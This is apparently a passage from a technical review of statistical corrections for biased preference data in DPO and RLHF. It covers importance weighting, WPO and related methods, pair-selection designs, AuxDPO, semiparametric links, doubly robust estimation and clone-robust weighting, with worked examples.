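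If the builder selected pairs blindly and the model is correct, weighted and unweighted DPO converge to the same rewards, and the weights only add noise. Wooldridge (1999), in *Asymptotic Properties of Weighted M-Estimators for Variable Probability Samples*, proves that unweighted estimates are more precise under exogenous stratification, given a condition that correctly specified maximum likelihood satisfies. The loss of precision can be large. The economist Marc Bellemare uses the same weights as the bus example, 0.2 and 1.8, for a survey that oversamples a small group. They would also suit a dataset with half coding prompts, built for a chatbot whose users ask about code 10% of the time, with 0.2 for each coding pair. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision, is approximately

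$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With these weights, 1,000 pairs count as 610.

Weighting is less reliable for estimating the average of an effect that varies. Suppose people value longer answers in chat but not in coding, and users ask for each equally often. A reward model with a single coefficient for length should learn half of the chat value. But if the length differences within chat pairs have four times the variance of those within coding pairs, it learns about 80% of the chat value, even when chat and coding prompts are weighted equally. Friedman reports a similar example and notes that Solon and colleagues prefer to model the variation directly. A language model takes the prompt as input, so it can in principle learn a different value of length for each kind of task.

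Solon and colleagues also recommend reporting both weighted and unweighted results, because a large difference suggests endogenous sampling or a misspecified model. Wooldridge (2001), in *Asymptotic Properties of Weighted M-Estimators for Standard Stratified Samples*, derives formal tests of this kind. A developer could train DPO models with and without weights, using several random seeds to measure the noise, and compare their implicit rewards on the same pairs. Agreement would not prove that the dataset is sound, though, because selection that depends on the labels can leave data that fit Bradley-Terry perfectly but with the wrong rewards. Weights based only on the responses would not change those rewards.

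### The weight for a pair

Suppose the developer wants the loss that DPO would have on responses from a policy $\pi$, but the responses came independently from $\mu$. Dividing the probability of a record under the target by its probability in the dataset gives

$$w(x,y_1,y_2) = \frac{\rho(x)\,\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi(y_2 \mid x)\,p^*}{\rho(x)\,\mu(y_1 \mid x)\,\mu(y_2 \mid x)\,p^*} = \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\mu(y_1 \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\mu(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

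The prompt distribution and the annotators' preferences cancel in the importance weight, leaving one probability ratio for each response. The weight is the same whichever response won, so it changes how much a pair counts but not the odds that one response beats the other. It therefore can't undo a unanimity filter or any other selection that depends on the labels.

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log weight is a sum of log ratios over every token in both responses. Suppose each response has 200 tokens, and the log ratios are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, a small difference roughly equal to that between giving a token a 50% and a 55% chance. The log weight of a pair then has variance $400 \times 0.1^2 = 4$.

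The log weight is a sum of 400 independent terms, so it is close to normal and the weight is approximately lognormal. If the log weight has variance $s^2$, the effective sample size is a fraction $e^{-s^2}$ of the actual one. Here $s^2 = 4$, so the fraction is $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, and 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about 183. The top 1% of pairs account for 37% of the total weight. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per token, the variance is 16, and a single pair could dominate the whole dataset. Real log ratios are probably not independent. If a whole response is in a style that the policy rarely uses, many of its tokens will be unlikely together, which increases the variance.

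In the same approximation, the effective fraction is $e^{-4D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\mu$ for one response. The example above has $D = 1$. The DPO policies that Song and colleagues trained on TL;DR had divergences of 49 to 69 from the reference policy, far too large for exact weights to be useful.

### Trading variance for bias

Practical methods therefore change the weights to reduce variance. Clipping replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. Length normalization raises each response's probability ratio to the power of one over its length, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. With either change, the weighted data no longer exactly match the target distribution.

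The table shows the effect on the 10,000 pairs above. The last column is for the pairs with raw weights above 2.7, which make up 6.7% of the dataset and are the most typical of the target policy.

| Weights | Effective number of pairs | Share of total weight on the most typical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 183 | 69% |
| Capped at 10 | 1,500 | 57% |
| Capped at 2.7 | 2,900 | 37% |
| Length-normalized | almost 10,000 | 6.8% |
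| None | 10,000 | 6.7% |

A low cap keeps much of the correction. Length normalization removes nearly all of the variance, but also nearly all of the correction. In this example, the normalized weights have a standard deviation of 1%.

### Weighted preference optimization

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known weighted version of DPO, which multiplies each pair's loss by $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, the product of the current model's probabilities for the two responses. The paper derives this weight from a thought experiment in which one draws a prompt, samples two responses from the current model, and keeps them only if the preference dataset contains that pair, using the recorded winner as the label. If this procedure ran forever, each recorded pair would appear in proportion to the product. Nobody could run it in practice, because a model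 would almost never reproduce two long responses word for word, but weighting the loss has the same effect without any sampling.

The raw product is tiny and varies enormously, so Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This creates another problem. A model is less certain on some prompts than on others, so even its own responses would get low weights on those prompts. They therefore divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that point:

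$$w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

For example, if the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the denominator is the sum of their squares, $0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38$. The most likely token then scores $0.5/0.38 \approx 1.32$ and the least likely $0.2/0.38 \approx 0.53$. The model's own responses get weights close to 1, and responses it is unlikely to generate get lower weights. A pair's weight is the product of the weights of its two responses.

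Training treats the weights as constants when it calculates the gradient. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by making every response in the dataset unlikely.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback's off-policy pairs and on a hybrid dataset, for which they drew five responses per prompt from the starting model and one from GPT-4 Turbo. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over five runs:

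| Model and pairs | No training | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, off-policy | 9.5 | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| Mistral-7B, hybrid | 9.5 | 37.9 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, off-policy | 26.0 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, hybrid | 26.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |

Weighting added between 1.6 and 5.6 points, while the standard deviation across runs was at most 1.7. Changing the dataset had a much larger effect. With ordinary DPO, the hybrid pairs added 16 to 17 points over the off-policy ones. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the hybrid responses and labeled them, and it was also the baseline and judge in AlpacaEval. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that weighting doesn't close the gap with on-policy data.

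The adjustment for the model's uncertainty accounted for more than half of the gain on Mistral's off-policy pairs; without it, the score was 22.0. The same weights also raised IPO's score from 25.0 to 29.4. They raised the score of KTO, which learns from unpaired responses, from 14.9 to 21.1.

In another experiment, weighting pairs by the losing response alone did about as well as weighting by both responses, while weighting by the winning response alone usually did worse than ordinary DPO. This casts doubt on the idea that WPO works by reproducing the on-policy distribution, because then both weights should matter. WPO may instead help because it pushes down less on losing responses that are already unlikely, which cause problems in Yan and colleagues' theory of DPO. As training makes a losing response less likely, its weight falls further.

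### The missing denominator

WPO's weight does not include $\mu$. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that the weight therefore corrects for off-policy sampling only if $\mu$ is uniform, which is not true of any useful language model.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible formal answers and 1,000 casual ones, and answers within each style are equally likely. 90% of the source's answers are formal, compared with half of the current policy's. The policy therefore gives every answer the same probability, so weighting by that probability changes nothing, and formal answers keep 90% of the total weight. Dividing the policy's probability by the source's gives the correct weights, $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ for a formal answer and $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for a casual one, so each style gets half of the total weight.

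The thought experiment behind WPO correctly gives the distribution of the policy's responses among the recorded pairs. But those pairs overrepresent the kinds of response their source produces most often, and WPO doesn't adjust for that.

Ackermann and colleagues accept that WPO's weight may be reasonable when the source's probabilities are unknown, and they say WPO consistently improved on DPO in their experiments. In their main results, however, WPO beat DPO in three of six settings and lost in the other three. The differences ranged from 3.3 points in WPO's favor to 3.1 points against it.

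### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Ackermann and colleagues apply the full pair weight to reward models rather than to DPO. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy starts to produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If the reward model is misspecified, the best fit to the original responses is generally not the best fit to the new ones.

The method trains in rounds. After every 100,000 training samples, it refits the reward model to the same labeled pairs, weighted towards the current policy, and then continues reinforcement learning with the new reward model. It needs no new labels, and in one timing test it increased total training time by about a fifth.

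The weighted estimate provably converges to the best available reward model for the current policy. The bound on its error is proportional to $W$, the largest possible weight, and one term in the bound is proportional to $W/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ labeled pairs. Raising the maximum weight from 1 to 10 therefore requires 100 times as many labels to keep that term the same.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators and also to evaluate the results. On TL;DR summaries, three rounds of the method raised Pythia-1B's win rate against reference summaries to 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the win rates were 89.6% and 80.5%. On a set of short chatbot tasks, the gains were 3 to 4 points.

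But the weights probably contributed little to these gains. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues limited each raw weight to at most 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001. No pair could then count for more than 1.002, and even a pair with a raw weight of $e^{-100}$ still counted for about 0.9. Their own ablation, on Pythia-1B with one random seed, points the same way:

| Training | Win rate |
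|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Also resetting the value network and optimizer | 60.0% |
| Also measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

The second and third rows each change one thing in ordinary training. Most of the improvement in the two-round version comes from moving the reference policy for the KL penalty. The weighted reward model and the resets together add about 1 point, while the full method's results varied by 2 to 3 points across seeds. In a separate test with less severe flattening, an exponent of 0.03 gave 72.2% and 0.001 gave 74.3%, with no clear trend in between. The theory behind the method is sound, but these experiments barely test it.

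### Capped weights in DPO

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop DPO from drifting too far from the reference policy. For each response in a preference pair, it divides the current policy's probability by the reference policy's, then weights the pair by the product of the two ratios, up to a cap. When the trained policy is still close to the reference policy, the DPO loss contains a term proportional to the square of the difference in log ratios between winner and loser. The gradient of this term matches that of the KL penalty if the responses come from the current policy. When they come from the reference policy instead, the match gets worse as the two policies separate, and the weighting restores it.

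On TL;DR with a very weak penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), DPO and most of the alternatives tested reached their best results after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, while the weighted version kept its performance. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to the dataset's chosen responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. The difference on AlpacaEval was only half a point.

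Early stopping may explain the result better than a change of distribution. The weighted policy stopped moving at a KL divergence of about 30. At that distance, the lognormal approximation gives a typical pair from the reference policy a weight of about $e^{-60}$. A cap limits only large weights, so nearly every pair stops contributing. Nguyen and colleagues also observed the weights falling during training and described the effect as implicit early stopping. Early stopping is useful, but it doesn't give the policy much accurate information about its own new responses.

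The best cap in the tests was 2.7. The tests also used UltraFeedback, whose responses came from many other models, so dividing by the reference policy's probability does not give the correct ratio.

### Using the weight as a measurement

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses WPO's weight to measure how closely responses match the policy, then creates better-matched responses. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes the first two to eight tokens of a response, and the model being trained writes the rest. On Gemma-2-9B, the average weight was 0.91 for the model's own responses, 0.54 for Qwen's and 0.90 for the combined ones. The combined responses still had nearly the same reward-model scores as Qwen's.

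Ordinary DPO on the combined responses scored 71.9 on AlpacaEval, compared with 68.4 for on-policy and 65.8 for off-policy pairs. For Llama-3-8B, the corresponding scores were 50.6, 48.1 and 46.9. The runs on combined data used learning rates and prefix lengths chosen by search, while the on-policy runs used recommended settings, so part of the gain may come from tuning.

The paper also shows that weighting can help or hurt. Gemma scored 68.4 with DPO and 75.7 with WPO on responses that it had rewritten from Qwen's, which had an average weight of 0.68. On the better-matched combined responses, WPO added only 1.2 points. A real correction should produce a larger gain on less familiar data. But for Llama-3, WPO reduced the score on the combined responses from 50.6 to 37.4. Wang and colleagues suspect that WPO made Llama-3 forget earlier training, though they didn't test this.

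### Unknown sources and missing responses

Exact weights require the probability the source gave each response. Developers of closed models rarely provide it, and many public datasets combine responses from several models. When all the sources are known, $\mu$ is the average of their probabilities, weighted by how many responses each supplied. These probabilities also depend on the sampling settings, since a model gives the same response a different probability at a temperature of 0.7 than at a temperature of 1.

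The way pairs are selected also changes the denominator of the importance weight. If the dataset builder draws five responses to a prompt and keeps the best and worst, the probability of getting a particular pair is proportional to $\mu(y_1 \mid x)\,\mu(y_2 \mid x)\,q^3$, where $q$ is the probability that another response scores between them. Using only $\mu(y_1 \mid x)\,\mu(y_2 \mid x)$ as the denominator would leave pairs with large score gaps over-represented.

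If the source's probabilities are unavailable, one can train a classifier to distinguish the policy's responses from the dataset's. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, its odds that a response came from the policy estimate $\pi/\mu$. But long responses from different models are often easy to distinguish, so the odds will be extreme and the variance will be as high as before.

Including some on-policy pairs helps more. If 10% of the pairs come from the target policy, the probability of any pair in the mixture is at least a tenth of its probability under the target, so no weight can exceed 10 and the effective sample size is at least about 10% of the actual one. Ackermann and colleagues' cap of 10 comes from the same formula, but they applied it without adding any on-policy pairs. Adding them also provides labels for responses the target policy is likely to produce. These bounds hold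 only while the policy stays close to the one that generated those pairs.

Weighting can't make up for responses that the source never produces, just as it couldn't replace the families that the income experiments excluded. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models give every possible response some probability, so the ratio always exists. In practice, though, samplers often exclude unlikely tokens, and a response with a probability of one in a billion won't appear in a dataset of 60,000 pairs. Weighting then estimates the loss on only the part of the policy's output that the source could have produced. Nguyen and colleagues consider this helpful, because training doesn't extrapolate from responses without labels. But the probabilities of unseen responses can still change, because the weighted loss, like the ordinary DPO loss, doesn't constrain them.

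Weighting towards the current policy can also waste the most useful data. An excellent response from a stronger model gets a low weight because the policy rarely gives such responses.

### Networks that fit all their training data

When a model can't fit every observation, importance weights influence where it makes mistakes. A large network may fit every observation, leaving no mistakes for the weights to shift. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times as much weight as the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but with more epochs the effect faded until the weighted and unweighted networks behaved alike. The same happened when they flipped 5% of the labels, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

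L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. The influence of the importance weights therefore depended on a setting unrelated to the sampling problem. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) repeats this concern.

The logistic loss explains why. Suppose the model can adjust each pair's reward gap independently, and training follows the gradient of the DPO loss. For a pair with weight $w$, the gap $z$ then grows at a rate of $w\,\sigma(-z)$, so after time $t$ it is approximately $\ln(wt)$ for large gaps. At the start, the gap for a pair with a weight of 10 grows ten times as fast as the gap for a pair with a weight of 1. By time 10 it is only about twice as wide, and by time 1,000,000 it is only 17% wider. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) provides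 a formal theory of this fading. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple argument for linear classifiers. A whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating a data point. Long training on separable data leads to the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest points, and repeating a point doesn't move that boundary.

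Wang, Chatterji and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. The logistic loss falls exponentially as the gap grows. When they replaced it with a loss that falls more slowly, as a power of the gap, the weights still had an effect after the network had fit all its data. Test accuracy on image datasets improved by as much as 9% over weighted cross-entropy. But DPO's logistic loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, so with a different loss the implicit rewards would no longer be maximum likelihood estimates of people's rewards.

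The fading may be less of a problem for DPO than for classifiers, for two reasons. First, DPO usually runs for only a few epochs. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases, the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to lose their effect, far more than the usual three or four epochs of training. Second, DPO's policy depends on the size of the reward gap, while a classifier uses only the sign of its output. In the example above, the absolute difference between the two gaps stays near $\ln 10 = 2.3$ however long training continues. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is a difference of 23 in the log odds of the two responses.

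That difference is still not a correction towards the true rewards, because with one label per pair, a fully flexible model keeps widening the gaps as long as it trains, and the weights mainly determine how quickly they grow. The benefit of weighting in DPO therefore depends on when training stops, so a developer should tune the stopping point separately for weighted and unweighted runs.

Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples changed the network's predictions even when weighting them did not. A developer could use the weights to remove pairs at random, keeping each with a probability proportional to its weight. In the chatbot dataset of 1,000 pairs, half with coding prompts, this would keep all 500 non-coding pairs and about one in nine of the coding pairs, or about 556 in total.

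## Corrections through data collection and model design

Weighting can only change how much each comparison already in a dataset counts. Developers can also choose better pairs to label before paying for labels, or change the model they fit once they have them.

### Pairs that push the policy the right way

For a partially trained policy, the gradient of the DPO loss can point in a different direction from the gradient of the objective it is meant to optimize. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) chooses response pairs that align the two gradients.

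Let $\hat\Delta$ be the difference between two responses' implicit rewards and $\Delta^*$ the true difference. When these are close, the pair pushes the policy in proportion to $\sigma'(\hat\Delta)\,(\Delta^* - \hat\Delta)$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. The gradient of the true objective averages $\Delta^* - \hat\Delta$ over pairs drawn from the current policy, without the slope. The slope is 0.25 for a gap of 0 and 0.105 for a gap of 2, so DPO on ordinary on-policy pairs pays too little attention to pairs that the policy already separates. Sampling each pair in proportion to $1/\sigma'(\hat\Delta)$ would cancel the slope, and

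$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}.$$

The 2 corresponds to ordinary on-policy pairs. The other two terms correspond to pairs with one response from each of two altered policies, $\pi^+ \propto \pi_\theta e^{\hat r}$ and $\pi^- \propto \pi_\theta e^{-\hat r}$. $\pi^+$ exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and $\pi^-$ partly reverses them.

In practice, PILAF draws both responses from the current policy half the time and one from each altered policy the other half. To sample from $\pi^+$, it multiplies the current model's next-token scores by $1+\beta$ and subtracts $\beta$ times the reference model's. Generating a pair takes about 1.5 times as much compute as usual, but labelling costs the same. The even split approximates the exact rule. If implicit rewards among the policy's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the exact rule would use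 the altered policies 73% of the time.

The second argument for PILAF is statistical. For any sampling distribution, the precision of the learned parameters depends on the average of $\sigma(\Delta^*)\sigma(-\Delta^*)\,gg^\top$, where $g$ is the difference between the gradients of the two rewards. A pair is most informative when its responses are about equally good but their reward gradients differ greatly. Under the exact version of PILAF, this matrix is proportional to the curvature of the true objective at its optimum, so estimates are most precise in the directions where errors reduce the objective most. These results don't rule out a better sampling rule, although Feng and colleagues call PILAF optimal.

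They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model as the labeller. The iterative results are for a second round of training, and the objective is the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| How pairs were sampled | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Iterative: objective | Online: reward | Online: KL | Online: objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.7 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.1 |
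| Best and worst of eight by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.8 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference (with a modified loss) | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.8 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −9.0 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.3 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.4 |

In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training. But the labels came from a reward model and followed Bradley-Terry by construction, so the experiment provides little evidence about how PILAF works with human labelers.

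### Choosing which pairs to label

PILAF provides no benefit in the first round, because the current policy and the reference policy are the same, which makes both altered policies identical to them. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) address this round. They generate a large pool of responses for each prompt and ask which pairs are worth sending to annotators, since generating responses is cheap and human labels are expensive.

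A design $D$ gives the probability of choosing each pair. Two matrices determine how good it is. The first, $\Sigma_D$, is the average of $gg^\top$ over pairs drawn from $D$, and measures how much the comparisons reveal about each direction in the parameters. The second, $I$, is the policy's Fisher information, which measures how much a small error in each direction changes the policy. With $n$ labels, Han and colleagues prove that the DPO policy's shortfall on the true objective is at most

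$$\frac{C}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

with high probability once $n$ is large enough, where $\dagger$ denotes a generalized inverse and $C$ is a constant. They also prove that no method trained on the same comparisons can have an expected shortfall below $\frac{\beta}{2n}$ times the same trace, averaged over a prior on the true parameters. The recommended design minimizes the trace.

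For one prompt and a policy that can give each response any probability, the trace has a simple meaning. It is proportional to

$$\sum_{i<j} \pi_i \pi_j R_{ij},$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance between two responses in the comparison graph. A good design therefore makes the reward gap easy to estimate between responses that the policy often gives.

For example, a policy might give two responses 45% of the time each and eight others 1.25% of the time each. Comparing all pairs equally often gives a sum of 2.67, because too few labels go to the important comparison between the two common responses. Comparing pairs as often as the policy produces them, leaving out identical ones, gives exactly the same sum, because too few labels go to the rare responses. A design that spends 36% of the labels on comparing the two common responses with each other, and 8% on comparing each rare response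 with one of the common ones, gives 1.92. It therefore achieves the same bound with 28% fewer labels.

The ideal design depends on the true parameters, which nobody knows before collecting labels. Han and colleagues substitute the reference policy's parameters and prove that this does little harm if the optimal policy is close to the reference policy. In a simulation with 200 prompts and 16 responses to each, their design reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with Dope, an earlier design method, and by 58–61% compared with a one-batch version of ActiveDPO. Choosing pairs in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities did badly.

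They also trained Pythia-2.8B on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Pairs chosen by the design gave higher win rates than an arbitrary subset of the same size at all three sampling temperatures, as judged by GPT-4.1. The selection rule does not use the labels, apart from any influence they have through the starting model's earlier training on the winning responses.

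The bounds match only up to constants, which absorb the factor $\sigma(\Delta^*)\sigma(-\Delta^*)$. This factor is 0.25 for equally good responses but only 0.045 for a reward gap of 3. Because $\Sigma_D$ omits it, the design can use labels on comparisons whose winner is obvious.

### Efficient designs for the wrong model

Both methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, and their statistical guarantees also assume that the policy can express the true reward. If it can't, a design that is efficient in theory can produce a worse policy than one chosen carelessly.

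Suppose the policy gives three responses probabilities proportional to $(e^\theta, e^{-\theta}, e^{0.9\theta})$, the reference policy has $\theta = 0$, and the true rewards are $(-0.1, 0, 2)$. Raising $\theta$ would help because it makes response 3 more common. But the log-probability gap between responses 1 and 2 changes fastest with $\theta$, so the trace criterion would assign every label to that pair. Response 2 is slightly better than response 1, so DPO lowers $\theta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the average reward falls from 0.63 to 0.42. Comparing all three pairs equally often would instead raise it to 0.77.

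The first dataset would not reveal the mistake, since one parameter fits one pair perfectly. Using some of the labels on randomly chosen pairs would be sensible, because those pairs can reveal a poor fit. PILAF is less exposed to this problem because the argument about gradients holds even if the policy can't express the reward exactly. If preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry, though, there is no true reward for either method to recover, and the choice of pairs also determines which alternatives DPO ranks responses against.

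The same concern applies to personalized models. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that poorly selected pairs can lower the DPO loss while making responses less suited to the user.

### Auxiliary variables for a limited policy

AuxDPO, the modification of DPO by Gopalan and colleagues, tackles the limits of the policy class directly. Near the reference policy, many different rewards lead to the same best policy, because the policy can't respond to the differences between them. AuxDPO lets the loss explain part of the labels with differences of this kind. It adds an auxiliary variable $\delta$ to each response's implicit reward and requires that

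$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

on average over prompts.

In their three-response example, where too many comparisons of one pair made DPO favour the second-best response, the condition requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same $\delta$. The true rewards $(1, 2, 0)$ then split into $(-0.5, 0.5, 0)$, which the policy can express, and $(1.5, 1.5, 0)$, which $\delta$ absorbs. Every pair now fits exactly, so the number of comparisons of each pair no longer matters. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for large $\beta$, AuxDPO approximately recovers the policy that reinforcement learning would find with an accurate reward.

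On Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were large. These are accuracies on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning:

| Training data | No training | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 39.3 |
| Correct and incorrect MMLU-Pro answers | 25.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 52.0 |

The theory probably doesn't explain AuxDPO's results. The practical version replaces the theory's condition on the auxiliary variables $\delta$ with a penalty on the average of $\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the responses in the dataset. If those gradients are linearly independent, as is likely for a large model, the average is zero only if every $\delta$ is zero, so enforcing the condition strictly would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. With a finite penalty, the auxiliary variables can still absorb part of each label, which may help by preventing overfitting. The theory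 also requires an average over the reference policy's responses, but UltraFeedback's responses came from other models.

### Dropping the logistic link

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that responses have rewards and that a particular S-shaped curve, known as the link, turns reward gaps into win rates. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) keeps the rewards but lets the data determine the link, requiring only that a larger gap never lower the chance of winning. Economists, including Cosslett, developed such models for ordinary choice data.

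If the policy class contains the best policy, a pair's win probability depends only on the difference between its two log ratios, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The curve that maps this difference to a probability is unknown, so multiplying every difference by the same positive factor and adjusting the curve to match gives the same predictions. The labels therefore can't determine how far the policy should move from the reference. Instead, the developer sets a KL budget and rescales the trained policy to meet it.

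A KL budget corrects some of the distortions caused by filters. Requiring three annotators to agree changes the link from $\sigma(\Delta)$ to $\sigma(3\Delta)$, and majority voting changes it to another increasing function of $\Delta$. Under the budget, neither change alters the target policy if the dataset builder applies the same rule to every pair. Favouring one source's wins can still alter it, because the shift depends on which source wrote each response as well as on the reward gap.

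An unknown link can also fit some disagreement among annotators. In the earlier example where half the annotators were indifferent, A beat B 73% of the time, B beat C 73%, and A beat C 75%. A link that rises steeply and then flattens fits these numbers. But any single rising link implies strong transitivity, so it can't fit the case where a 60% majority prefers A to both other responses while everyone prefers B to C.

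Kallus proposes three ways to fit the model:

- **Profiling** finds the best rising curve for each candidate policy. It converges to the right policy under the paper's assumptions, but Kallus proves no rate.
- **Orthogonalizing** estimates the curve by smoothing the labels against the current reward gaps. Errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy.
- **Ranking** avoids estimating the curve by comparing pairs with other pairs. If $s_i$ is the winner's log ratio minus the loser's in pair $i$, the practical version minimizes $\ln(1+e^{-s_i-s_j})$ over pairs of pairs, whereas DPO minimizes $\ln(1+e^{-\beta s_i})$ over single pairs.

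The data must include every kind of pair that the reference policy could produce, and enough sets of three responses in which every pair is compared. For responses A, B and C in such a set, the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, which prevents the fitted curve from stretching some gaps and compressing others.

In a simulation with 1,000 pairs, Kallus replaced the logistic curve with one that is nearly flat for small gaps. At the most extreme setting, a gap of 1 gives a 56% chance of winning and a gap of 2 gives 94%. All the methods did well with the logistic curve. As the curve became less logistic, DPO got steadily worse and the orthogonalized method did best. On Qwen3-0.6B, with simulated labels for 5,000 prompts, the ranking method was the most stable of the three. That test had only four runs, and Kallus advises reading its results qualitatively.

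### Combining a preference model with weights

Combining a preference model with importance weights can correct for errors in either one. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a policy's responses beat those in the dataset. A preference model can predict this rate, but its errors bias the estimate. Importance weighting needs no preference model, but it requires the probability of each response under the source that generated it. The paper's estimator starts with the model's prediction and adds an importance-weighted average of the model's errors on the recorded labels.

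For example, suppose the source gives A and B equally often, A beats B 75% of the time, and the policy always gives A. The true win rate is 62.5%, counting a comparison of A with itself as half a win. A preference model that always predicts 50% underestimates this by 12.5 points, and the correction adds those 12.5 points back if it uses the correct weight of 2 on A. If the preference model is right, its average error is zero and the weights don't matter. If the model always predicts 50% and the developer also mistakenly thinks the source gives A 80% of the time, the weight is 1.25 and the estimate is 57.8%. The remaining error of 4.7 points is the product of the model's 12.5-point error and the weight's 37.5% error.

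Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, the estimator converges to the truth if either ingredient is correct, and that otherwise its bias depends on the product of their errors. In 500 simulations on film reviews, the estimator's error stayed large only when both were wrong.

Each weight involves one response instead of two, which reduces the variance. With 200-token responses and the small token-level differences used earlier, the effective sample size is about 14% of the actual one, compared with 1.8% for pair weights. The weights are still impractical for policies far from the source, so Xu and colleagues clip them. Clipping makes the result depend more on the preference model.

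On TL;DR summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge, the method beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as well as DPO and seven of its variants. Its win rates against the variants ranged from 57.5% to 98.5%. The 98.5% was against IPO, which suggests that the IPO run had gone wrong. On dialogue, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model only matched DPO. Because the method has the same objective as IPO, it measures success against the dataset's responses more accurately but does not make those responses a better basis for comparison.

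### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give nearly the same answer several times. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that these near-copies can change the rewards learned by the standard method, maximum likelihood with a penalty on large rewards.

In the example with the 60% majority, B overtakes A once C makes up more than 20% of the sample. Suppose a dataset has four wordings of A, four of B and one of C, all compared equally often. C makes up 11% of the sample, and A ranks first. Adding three paraphrases of C raises its share to 33% and moves B into first place, although the paraphrases contain no new information about what people want.

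The remedy is to weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. The space consists of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Each comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. Adding a near-copy of a response mostly splits that response's weight between the two, so the total weight for that kind of response hardly changes. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with these weights, a copy's effect on the rewards becomes arbitrarily small as the copy gets closer to the original, if similar texts have similar rewards.

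They tested this by using GPT-4o-mini to answer the prompt "Describe Paris" and to simulate three types of annotator. Under the standard method, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art, while the rewards under the weighted method stayed roughly the same.

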